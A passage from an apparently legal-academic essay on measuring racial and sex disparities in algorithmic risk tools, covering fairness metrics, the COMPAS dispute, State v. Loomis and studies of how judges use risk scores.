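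Workday also argues that a court must decide separately for each job whether it acted as an employer's agent, since recruiters at each company decide whom to reject. If Lin accepts this, she may also have to split the evidence by job. A single vacancy rarely has enough applicants over 40 to show a statistically significant gap, so a small bias in thousands of vacancies could go undetected in every one. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

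## Which difference between groups should count

The employment cases mostly compare how often each group succeeds. A risk score is a prediction that researchers can check against later events, so they can also compare how often it is wrong for each group. A tool can look fair on one comparison and unfair on another.

### Four measures of a gap

Suppose officials release all 10,000 people in the running example, and researchers record who reoffends within two years. In both groups, 60% of flagged people and 20% of unflagged people reoffend.

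| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reoffended | 1,200 | 600 |
| Flagged and did not reoffend | 800 | 400 |
| Not flagged and reoffended | 600 | 800 |
| Not flagged and did not reoffend | 2,400 | 3,200 |

The selection rate is another name for the flag rate, 40% in group A and 20% in group B.

A tool is calibrated if a given score means the same probability of the outcome in every group. This tool is calibrated because, in every group, a flagged person has a 60% chance of reoffending and an unflagged person has a 20% chance.

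The false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool flagged, is 25% in group A (800 of 3,200) and 11% in group B (400 of 3,600). The false negative rate, the share of people who reoffended whom the tool did not flag, is 33% in group A (600 of 1,800) and 57% in group B (800 of 1,400).

A judge can therefore read a flag the same way for everyone. But group A members who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged as group B members who would not reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows how to calculate the resulting difference in punishment. If a flag adds a fixed penalty, the average difference between the two groups' non-reoffenders is that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If each flag adds 12 months in prison, group A's non-reoffenders serve about 1.7 months more on average than group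 B's.

### Why the measures conflict

The error rates differ because the groups have different base rates. The base rate is the share of a group that reoffends, 36% in A and 28% in B. Chouldechova links the quantities in one identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, *p* is the base rate, and PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The identity comes from counting flagged people. In group A, 60% of flagged people reoffend and 40% do not, so there are two non-reoffenders for every three reoffenders. The tool flags 1,200 reoffenders, so it also flags 800 non-reoffenders, or 25% of everyone in group A who does not reoffend.

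- Group A: 0.36/0.64 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.667 = 0.25
- Group B: 0.28/0.72 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.429 = 0.11

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both match unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. A developer might improve the tool so that it missed only 33% of group B's reoffenders, as in group A, while keeping PPV at 60%. Group B's false positive rate would then rise to 17%, still below group A's 25%.

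Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for average scores. A calibrated score cannot equalise the two groups' averages both among people who reoffend and among people who do not, except in special cases such as equal base rates or perfect prediction. If the example's tool gives flagged people a score of 0.6 and everyone else 0.2, the average score of people who do not reoffend is 0.30 in group A and 0.24 in group B.

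These results prove that some gap must exist, but they do not determine its size. Suppose that with a more accurate tool, 80% of flagged people and 10% of the others reoffended in both groups. With the same base rates, the false positive rates would be 12% and 7%, so the gap would shrink from 14 points to less than 5. A vendor who says that its error rates had to differ still has to explain why the gap is so large.

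The results also do not show that the base rates really differ, because researchers usually have to measure reoffending by arrests. They do not show which measure a court should prefer, either. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that the theorems mainly reveal conflicts among flawed criteria and do not limit what a fair tool can achieve.

### The COMPAS dispute

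In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, and kept the 11,757 who had been scored before trial. They matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in nearly 4% of a sample of the matches. They counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. They treated scores of 5 or more out of 10 as "higher risk", while Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, labelled those scores medium or high.

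| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

Northpointe replied that higher-risk scores were about equally reliable for both races, and that the different error rates were "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different scores. Anthony Flores and colleagues found that COMPAS was calibrated by race.

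In a rejoinder, ProPublica accepted that one would expect more Black defendants to receive high scores, but argued that COMPAS had gone too far. It had rated 59% of Black defendants as higher risk when police arrested only 51% again, and 35% of white defendants when police arrested 39%. But the calibrated tool in the running example does the same thing. It flags 40% of group A when 36% of the group reoffend, and 20% of group B when 28% reoffend. A tool that sorts people into two categories usually exaggerates the difference between groups unless its predictions are very accurate.

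The rejoinder also mistakenly describes the 45% and 23% as shares of the higher-risk defendants whom COMPAS misclassified. They are the shares of defendants not arrested again whom COMPAS had rated higher risk. Among those rated higher risk, COMPAS was wrong about 37% of Black defendants (805 of 2,174) and 41% of white defendants (349 of 854). *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), which argues on philosophical grounds against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, suggests that the measure appeals to people partly because it sounds like calibration.

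ProPublica also used a regression to control for age, sex, criminal history, the seriousness of the charge and later arrests. It reported that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score. That figure comes from an odds ratio of 1.61 and applies to the regression's baseline case, a man aged 25 to 45 with no earlier offences, charged with a felony and not arrested again. COMPAS does not use race, so the remaining gap has to come from inputs that the regression left out or measured roughly.

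Chouldechova reanalysed the data and confirmed both sides' main figures. COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race, and its false positive rates differed at every cut-off. The gap also appeared among defendants with short records and those charged only with misdemeanours. She calculated that, if higher-risk scores stayed equally reliable, COMPAS could equalise false positive rates only by missing about 70% of the Black defendants whom police later arrested, instead of 28%.

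Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of records unless police had arrested them again. Correcting this mistake lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It has little effect on the error rates, because each one is calculated within a single outcome group, but it lowers the reliability of a higher-risk score. If the error rates stay the same, Chouldechova's identity implies that police arrested about 52% of higher-risk defendants again, not the 61% in ProPublica's table. The figures behind Northpointe's argument about equal reliability therefore made COMPAS look more reliable than it was.

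The strongest evidence against COMPAS's calibration in these data concerned sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that police arrested women with a score of 7 about as often as men with a score of 5. ProPublica notes that Northpointe sold a separate scale for women, which Broward County did not use. A woman challenging her score could have pointed to that scale as a less discriminatory alternative, if sex-specific scores like the one in *Loomis* are lawful.

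### Different error rates without different treatment

Suppose the example's tool estimates everyone's risk correctly, so that each flagged person has a 60% chance of reoffending and everyone else has a 20% chance. The tool then applies the same standard to both groups. The false positive rates still differ, because a larger share of group A has a 60% risk, and 40% of people with that risk do not reoffend.

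Whether an official applied a double standard depends on how he treated borderline cases. An average over everyone he flagged, or everyone who did not reoffend, also includes people far from the border. The groups may have different proportions of such people, so their averages can differ even if he held them to the same standard. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

The same problem affects the outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed for detecting discrimination in lending. If a bank's Black borrowers repay more often than its white ones, the test suggests that the bank demanded more of Black applicants. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives a counterexample in which a bank lends to everyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. Its white applicants have either a 95% or a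 50% chance, and its Black applicants either 99% or 50%. Black borrowers therefore repay more often, at 99% against 95%, although the bank used the same cut-off for everyone.

Both ways of forcing the error rates to match have drawbacks. The agency could raise group B's false positive rate to 25% by flagging another 625 of its members, each with a 20% risk of reoffending. Or it could lower group A's to 11% by no longer flagging about 1,111 people, each with a 60% risk. About 670 of those 1,111 people would reoffend, and about 440 would not.

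Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore prefer a single cut-off based on the decision's benefits and harms. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining one person does harm, a judge should detain people with at least a 50% risk. They acknowledge that this assumes errors do the same harm whoever they affect. Detaining Black defendants could do more social harm, for example, which might justify a different cut-off.

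A group's false positive rate can fall without anyone being treated better. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 800 of the 3,200 arrested members of group A who would never reoffend, a false positive rate of 25%. If police then arrest another 3,200 such people and the tool flags none of them, the rate falls to 12.5%, but the same 800 people are still flagged.

The defence that different error rates come from different risks works only if the tool estimates individual risk well, and calibration does not prove this. Suppose the developer left out a fact that would have split group A's 2,000 flagged people into 1,000 with a 90% risk and 1,000 with a 30% risk. The average is 60%, so the tool is still calibrated, although it flags 1,000 people whom a better tool would have cleared. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, in which banks denied loans to whole neighbourhoods. A bank could score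 applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring their income, and its scores could still be calibrated. An expert who sees only the scores and outcomes cannot detect this problem, so a claimant needs the underlying data.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

Developers train risk tools on arrests or convictions because no record captures all reoffending, and researchers check the tools against the same records. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, the tool will overstate that group's risk. This is called label bias because the recorded outcome of each past case, its "label", is skewed.

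Suppose the example's reoffending figures are really arrest figures, and police arrest 90% of the reoffenders in group A and 70% of those in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 36% | 28% |
| Actually reoffended | 40% | 40% |
| Arrested again, among flagged people | 60% | 60% |
| Actually reoffended, among flagged people | 67% | 86% |

The groups reoffend at the same rate, but the tool flags twice as many people in group A as in group B. It is perfectly calibrated to arrests, though badly miscalibrated to actual reoffending. The true false positive rates are 22% and 5%, a larger ratio than the 25% and 11% in the arrest data. An analyst could not discover this from the arrest records alone, because they would look the same if police treated both groups alike and group A reoffended more often.

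The 90% and 70% are higher than real rates. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015 in which police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. How much the arrest gap between races reflects policing depends on the crime, and the evidence of skewed policing is strong for drug offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less distorted. But violent crime is much rarer, so predictions of it are less reliable. In ProPublica's data, only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime did so.

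### Comparing people with the same risk

Sentencing researchers disagreed about which variables to control for, and software makes this problem worse. A conventional score depends only on its inputs, so an expert who controls for all of them in enough detail will find no racial gap, whatever the inputs are. If a tool adds points for living in a mostly Black postcode, controlling for postcode hides the effect of those points.

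Jung and colleagues call this included-variable bias. They quote the legal scholar Ian Ayres on *Griggs*, where an expert who controlled for having a high school diploma would have found a smaller racial gap in Duke Power's hiring, because the diploma requirement itself excluded Black workers. The opposite mistake is omitted-variable bias, which judges suspected in Wolfgang's and Baldus's studies. Adding or removing controls to fix one problem often worsens the other.

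Their remedy, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps.

1. The researcher uses all the available information, including race, to estimate each person's risk of the outcome that the decision is meant to prevent.
2. She compares how often officials or tools act against members of each group who have the same estimated risk, and controls for nothing else.
3. She calculates how strongly an unrecorded fact would have to affect both the risk and the decision to explain away the remaining gap.

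Under this comparison, points added for postcode count as justified only as far as postcode predicts the outcome. If postcode adds 3 points to a score but residents are no more likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere, the comparison shows a gap.

Jung and colleagues tried the method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011. They estimated each person's chance of carrying a weapon from what officers had recorded before any search. Police searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same estimated chance. These gaps were substantially larger than those from a regression that controlled for every available variable, and they remained when the researchers allowed search policies to differ by location.

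The method needs a decision with a measurable aim, such as bail, and any label bias in that measure carries over into the results. It also has no outcome data for the people whom judges detained.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used random assignment to estimate those missing outcomes in their study of bail judges, then applied the same idea to software in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021). They trained a machine-learning model on New York bail cases without giving it defendants' race. The model recommended release for white defendants about 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, which was about three-quarters of the raw gap in its recommendations.

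The measure from Arnold and colleagues is stricter than the risk-adjusted regression from Jung and colleagues. Jung and colleagues compare people with the same *estimated risk*, while Arnold and colleagues compare people who *would behave the same way* if released, which amounts to combining the false positive and false negative gaps. In the running example, if everyone's risk really is 60% or 20%, people with equal risk get equal treatment, so the risk-adjusted gap is zero. But among people who would behave alike, the tool flags members of group A about 17 percentage points more often on average, compared with a raw gap of 20 points.

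An agency can fairly argue that, because it cannot know in advance how anyone will behave, it should answer only for how it treats people with the same apparent risk. But a defendant who would have kept the rules then suffers for the conduct of others who resemble him on paper. The two measures therefore suit different stages of a disparate impact case. The behaviour-based gap measures how heavy the burden on a group is, and the risk-based gap measures how much of that burden the agency's purpose does not explain.

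### Mayson and Hellman

Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, finds no useful legal guidance on which measure should matter. She thinks the debate over measures misses the main problem, which is that prediction projects the past into the future. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, any accurate prediction of arrests will rate them as riskier. She therefore thinks the choice of what to predict matters more than the inputs or the error rates.

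Mayson opposes adjusting a tool to equalise its results across groups. She argues that unless researchers know how often each group really offends, the adjusted scores match neither the data nor any demonstrable reality. She also opposes returning to judges' unaided predictions, which probably contain as much inequality in a less visible form. If no data fairly represent serious crime, she thinks officials should stop claiming to predict it, and should not predict "any arrest" instead because arrests are easier to count. If the data are fair, she thinks officials should respond to high risk with support where they can. If courts adopted her view, they would first ask whether the agency can defend the outcome it chose to predict.

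In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman argues for measuring fairness by the ratio of false positives to false negatives. She reasons that calibration concerns what an official should believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns what the official does to that person. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS wrongly rated 805 Black defendants as higher risk and 532 as lower risk, a ratio of 1.5. For white defendants the figures were 349 and 461, a ratio of 0.8. This suggests that the county was more willing to risk detaining a harmless Black defendant than a harmless white one.

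But a single cut-off can produce unequal ratios with no such preference. In the running example they are 1.3 and 0.5, although the tool treats everyone with the same risk identically. Hellman allows for this by treating an unequal ratio only as a reason to suspect unfairness. An unequal ratio would then be useful for a prima facie case, which the agency could answer by showing that its risk estimates are sound.

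### The cost of fairness

Researchers who oppose equalising error rates often warn that it would mean releasing more people who are dangerous. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reply in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that this warning depends on treating arrests as crimes.

They first compared Black people in the COMPAS data with others who had similar recorded characteristics, and found that Black people's risk scores were 12% to 19% higher. They call this an effect of race. But as with ProPublica's regression, the difference must come from inputs that the data omit or measure roughly, and those inputs could be either lawful reasons for a higher score or proxies for race.

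They then trained an ordinary statistical model on the data. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high risk in the original data and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions, so they conclude that such models amplify bias. The disparity did increase, but the increase may not come from anything the model learned about race. In the running example, sorting people into two categories is enough to turn a ratio of 1.3 in reoffending into a ratio of 2 in flags.

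Finally, they adjusted the model until it labeled nearly the same share of Black people and others as high risk. The table shows the adjusted model's errors, measured against later arrests.

| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Black people wrongly rated high risk | 63 | 2 |
| Black people wrongly rated low risk | 107 | 250 |
| Others wrongly rated high risk | 27 | 1 |
| Others wrongly rated low risk | 124 | 171 |

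Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that the adjusted model predicts arrests less accurately, but deny that this necessarily makes the public less safe. If police arrest Black people more often than their conduct warrants, some of those who are rated low risk and later arrested may be no more dangerous than white people whom the police never caught. In that case, an adjustment that removes only the bias in the arrest data would not reduce public safety.

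This is a good answer to anyone who treats lost accuracy in predicting arrests as a count of extra crimes, but it does not show that this adjustment was the right size. The adjusted model made only three wrong high-risk ratings, which suggests that it had almost stopped rating anyone as high risk, and two groups have nearly equal rates if both rates are close to zero. The adjusted model also missed 47 more people who were not Black, which over-policing of Black people cannot explain. Mayson's objection applies here too, because nobody can tell whether an adjustment corrects the bias or overshoots without knowing how far arrests differ from crimes.

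Still, given this argument, an agency that rejects a fairer tool because it is "less accurate" should have to say what the tool predicts less accurately, and why arrests are a good enough measure of the harm the agency wants to prevent.

### Matching measures to legal questions

| Legal question | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the tool burden one group more? | Selection rates |
| How often does it burden people who would have done nothing wrong? | False positive rates |
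| Does a score mean the same thing for each group? | Calibration |
| Does the tool's purpose justify the gap? | Risk-adjusted comparison |
| Is there a less discriminatory alternative? | All of these for both tools, and the number of reoffenders each one finds |
| Did anyone act because of race? | Documents and counterfactual tests |

Selection rates suit the first step of a disparate impact case, and the four-fifths rule compares them. COMPAS gave a low-risk score to 41% of Black defendants and 65% of white defendants, a ratio of 0.63, which is below four-fifths. This establishes a burden on Black defendants, whether or not people agree on who reoffended.

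An agency defending its tool will usually argue that its scores are calibrated. Calibration is necessary, since a score that overstates one group's risk is hard to defend, but redlining shows that it is not enough. The agency should also have to show that it used the relevant information it had and that its outcome measure is sound. If it does, a gap in false positive rates is weak evidence of unfair treatment, though the gap can still help a court estimate how much harm a better alternative would prevent.

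Comparing people of equal risk is a poor fit for California's Racial Justice Act, which compares people whose *conduct* was similar. A 19-year-old and a 50-year-old who committed the same robbery engaged in similar conduct, but a risk tool will normally score the younger man higher. A prosecutor who relies on the scores to charge him more severely cannot answer a claim under the Act merely by showing that the scores were calibrated. The prosecutor would have to defend predicted risk as a race-neutral reason for the charge, and predicted risk, like a longer criminal record, is open to the objection that it reflects biased policing.

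## Separating the tool's effect from the official's decision

The error rates and calibration figures in the COMPAS dispute describe the tool's recommendations. An official decides whether to detain someone the tool flags, and officials often decline to. A claimant therefore has to distinguish three quantities: the disparity in the tool's recommendations, the disparity in officials' final decisions, and the change the tool caused in those decisions.

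### A tool that narrowed the gap

Suppose that judges in the running example detained 38% of group A and 20% of group B before they had the tool. Now that they see its flags, which they may ignore, they detain 36% of group A and 20% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Detention rate before the tool | 38% | 20% | 18 points |
| Detention rate with the tool | 36% | 20% | 16 points |

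The gap in flags is larger than the old gap in detention, yet the gap in detention fell by 2 points. This can happen if judges ignore some flags but take the absence of a flag as a reason to release people they would once have detained. The fall may also be due to chance. If 10,000 people came before the judges in each period, a 2-point change is about 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 11% of the time.

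The net figure can also hide changes in both directions. Out of 5,000 people in group A, the judges detained 1,900 before the tool was introduced and 1,800 after. They may have released 400 people whom they would previously have detained and detained 300 whom they would previously have released, leaving those 300 worse off even though the group's detention rate fell.

### Choosing a baseline

Whether the tool did harm depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a neighbouring county started with the same detention rates and never bought the tool, and a new state bail law cut its rates to 33% and 20% over the same period. Suppose also that an equally accurate tool from a rival vendor would have left a gap of 10 points.

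| Baseline | Gap at the baseline | The actual 16-point gap is |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 0 points | 16 points wider |
| The same judges before the tool | 18 points | 2 points narrower |
| The county without the tool | 13 points | 3 points wider |
| The rival tool | 10 points | 6 points wider |

An agency will naturally compare its results with its own past, which makes it hard to separate the tool's effect from that of other reforms. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) notes that where researchers reported good results, the jurisdiction had often adopted the tool as part of a wider reform. In the example, the bail law narrowed the neighbouring county's gap by 5 points, so the tool apparently cancelled 3 points of the improvement. This comparison of two changes, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that both counties would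 have changed by the same amount without the tool.

The right baseline depends on what the claimant wants. If she asks a court to stop the county from using the tool, she should have to show that the gap is wider with the tool than it would be if judges now decided without it. Otherwise the court might remove a tool that was helping her group. If she wants the county to buy the rival tool, that tool is the baseline. If she objects to the detentions themselves, she need not prove that the tool changed anything, because the county is responsible for its judges' decisions with or without software. A rule that always used past practice as the baseline would favour the agencies with the worst records, since a county with a past gap of 30 points could defend almost any tool.

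In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a state agency's written test for promotion. The agency then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The US Supreme Court held that the higher promotion rate for Black candidates did not excuse the test, because Title VII protects individual applicants as well as groups. But a candidate who failed the Connecticut test could go no further, whereas a judge can still release a defendant whom a tool has flagged. The Court's reasoning therefore fits Louisiana's TIGER score, which bars prisoners from parole hearings, better than it fits advisory tools. A claimant who challenges an advisory tool should also have to show that officials act on its flags.

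### State v. Loomis

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the leading American decision on advisory scores, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the role of risk scores in Loomis's sentence. Prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The report the judge received before sentencing included COMPAS scores that rated Loomis a high risk for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether to imprison someone, but the prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

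Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process in three ways.

One of Loomis's complaints was that he could not check the accuracy of his scores, because Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret and he could not see how it weighted his answers. The court replied that he could check the answers themselves. His report listed 21 of them, including 12 earlier arrests, and he was free to argue that the resulting scores were wrong. This helps a defendant whose record contains a mistake, but not one whose record is right and whose formula gives some fact too much weight.

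Loomis also argued that the scores were group data and denied him an individualized sentence. A defence expert, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not know which state's population COMPAS had compared him with. The court agreed that the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual, and that a sentence resting mainly on a score might violate due process. It thought that considering a score alongside other factors gave the judge more complete information.

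Loomis's last complaint was that COMPAS took sex into account. He believed that being male raised his score, while the state said the program only compared him with other men. He cited *Craig v. Boren*, but because he had not brought an equal protection claim, the court considered only due process. It held that using sex made the scores more accurate. It also held that Loomis had not proved by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on his sex, which is hard to do when nobody in the courtroom knows how the program uses that information.

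The court did limit the use of the scores. Judges may use them to divert low-risk people from prison, to set the conditions of supervision, and to help decide whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the determinative factor in the decision about supervision. In practice these rules overlap, since a judge who finds that a man cannot safely stay in the community will usually imprison him. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence, and every presentence report with COMPAS scores must carry these warnings:

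- The vendor has kept secret how the tool weights factors and calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs constant monitoring.
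- The developer designed it for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

Loomis lost because the Wisconsin Supreme Court found that the score had not determined his sentence. Judge Horne had said after the challenge that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it. The court accepted this, although Horne had given the risk assessment as one of his reasons for ruling out probation. He may have been right, but a judge cannot decide a case again as if he had never seen the score, so such a statement is weak evidence.

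Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider a score but not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She noted that the lawyers had few answers when the justices asked how COMPAS worked, yet the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. *Algorithmic Injustice* argues that the decision failed to protect due process. Loomis's petition to the US Supreme Court, recorded in SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, objected to the use of race as well as sex, though COMPAS does not use race as an input. The Court asked for the federal government's view, then declined the case in June 2017.

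The court in *Loomis* allowed group statistics to count against an individual defendant, but the court in *McCleskey* had refused to accept such statistics as proof of bias in an individual case. A state can defend both results by arguing that nobody can have direct evidence of a future crime, whereas the motives of McCleskey's jurors were a past fact. The COMPAS risk score was also supposed to be one factor among several, while McCleskey relied on his statistical study alone. But if statistics can inform a sentence, they can also inform a claim of bias, so the consistent position would be to admit them for both purposes and never let them decide an individual case alone.

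### How judges use scores in Virginia and Kentucky

Nobody can verify what Judge Horne would have done without the score, but researchers have measured how often scores change decisions in general.

In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies. The guidelines recommended diversion, a sentence without jail or prison, for defendants who scored below a cut-off. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation influenced judges, although they diverted fewer than half of the defendants who received it.

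To find the tool's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in sentences for defendants who were eligible for scoring with the change for those who were not. Incarceration of eligible defendants stayed the same, apparently because judges became stricter with people who missed the cut-off. Stevenson and Doleac found no measurable change in the racial gap across the state, but they could not rule out a 12% relative increase in Black defendants' sentences.

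The result was different among the half of judges who responded most strongly to the cut-off. Black defendants' sentences grew about 17% longer relative to white defendants' sentences, and their chance of incarceration rose by about 4 points, though the second figure is less certain. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more lenient toward white defendants with high scores. Stevenson and Doleac call this a red flag but hesitate to generalise from it, because these judges may differ from others in more than their use of the score.

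Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if every judge had followed the tool. Black defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 3.7 percentage points relative to white defendants', but this increase shrank and lost its statistical significance when the simulation gave some diverted defendants short jail terms. For defendants under 23, the relative increase would have been 15 points, compared with an actual increase of 4. Stevenson and Doleac attribute the difference between the two groups to how judges sentenced before the tool. Judges were already harsher toward Black defendants, so following the tool would have changed less for them than for young defendants, toward whom judges had been lenient. Both groups had high scores, so an auditor who saw only the scores would have missed this difference.

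The timing of a lawsuit would also have mattered, because judges diverted low-risk defendants 45–50% of the time in the early years and 35–40% later. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), confirms that judges' discretion shaped most of the tool's effect, and that the tool brought no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

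In Kentucky, officials created a disparity that was mostly absent from the recommendations. The state has used a formula to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011, two years before the state adopted the PSA, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges already had access to the scores, and the scoring method did not change. Albright (2024) could therefore isolate the effect of the recommendation in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* by comparing these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law made no recommendation.

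The recommendation raised the share of defendants who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law took effect, judges had treated the two groups about equally when their scores were low or moderate. If judges had followed the recommendation every time, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their scores were higher on average. In practice, they were 9.3 points less likely.

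Most of the unequal response came from differences between judges rather than within any one judge's courtroom, because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less. Albright suggests that these judges may have expected the recommendation to give them less political cover if someone they released committed a crime. Judges as a whole also changed their decisions much less than the law encouraged. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimate that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 points, compared with 37 if judges had followed the tool.

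A claimant who measured only Kentucky's recommendations would have found about a third of the gap in judges' decisions. The state could answer that the reform also helped Black defendants, though by less. But if the state had required judges to give a written reason for departing from the recommendation, it might have spread the benefit more evenly.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

Both states adopted their tools for everyone at once, so researchers had to look for substitute comparison groups. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers could create a comparison group by running a randomized trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim results from that trial, covering 1,891 first arrests. A judge decided whether to require cash bail or to release the person on a signature bond, which costs nothing upfront. The researchers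 calculated the PSA's recommendation in every case but showed it to the judge in a random half. Their counts give the following rates of cash bail.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

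The total hardly changed, but the judge shifted some cash bail from people with a favourable recommendation to people with an unfavourable one, much as Virginia's judges had done. The 8-point rise in the top row is about 2.2 standard errors, and the 3-point fall below it is about 1.8.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in how often the judge made mistaken decisions, either overall or among white and non-white arrestees. One such mistake is requiring cash bail from someone who would have kept the rules on a signature bond. Always following the PSA's recommendations would have meant requiring cash bail in about 36% of cases and making more mistakes of this kind, especially for non-white arrestees. An audit of the recommendations alone would therefore have exaggerated the harm to non-white arrestees in this county.

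A trial this small could find no effect even if the tool changed the racial gap. With roughly 450 non-white and 500 white arrestees in each half, the margin of error for a change in the cash bail gap is about 8 points either way. A trial would need about 62,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point change like the one in the running example. The same judge also decided both halves, so he may have learned from the recommendations he saw and applied the lesson to cases where he saw none. That would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was.

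In an earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai and Jiang (2020) found suggestive evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient to women regardless of their risk and stricter with men it rated as risky.

The top row of the table is also relevant to the "exactly the same" defence in *Loomis*. Among people who were recommended for cash bail and received it, the recommendation changed the outcome in at least 8 of every 52 cases, or about 16%. By Brennan's method, none of them could say that the recommendation had probably made the difference in their own case. A judge in that position who says the score did not matter will usually be right, but he can't tell which cases are the exceptions. The Dane County trial concerned bail and a different tool, so the 16% does not apply directly to *Loomis*.

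### When overriding the tool helps

Some researchers think that judges should defer to software more. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on bail cases that courts had randomly assigned to judges, then simulated letting the model choose whom to detain. *Man and Machine*, a review of this research by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reports that crime, which Kleinberg's team measured mainly as missed court dates, could have fallen by up to 24.7%, or the jail population by up to 41.9%. Racial disparities could have shrunk at the same time. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%.

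The simulation has the model make the decisions, so it estimates what a county could gain by replacing its judges, not by advising them. Stevenson and Doleac also suspect that such simulations overstate judges' mistakes, because a judge who releases a risky 19-year-old may be showing mercy rather than misjudging the risk.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined 62 bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges more often detained people with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses predict misconduct poorly. An agency cannot rebut a disparity just by pointing out that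 a human made the final decision, because the human may have corrected the tool's errors or added to them, and this can differ between courtrooms.

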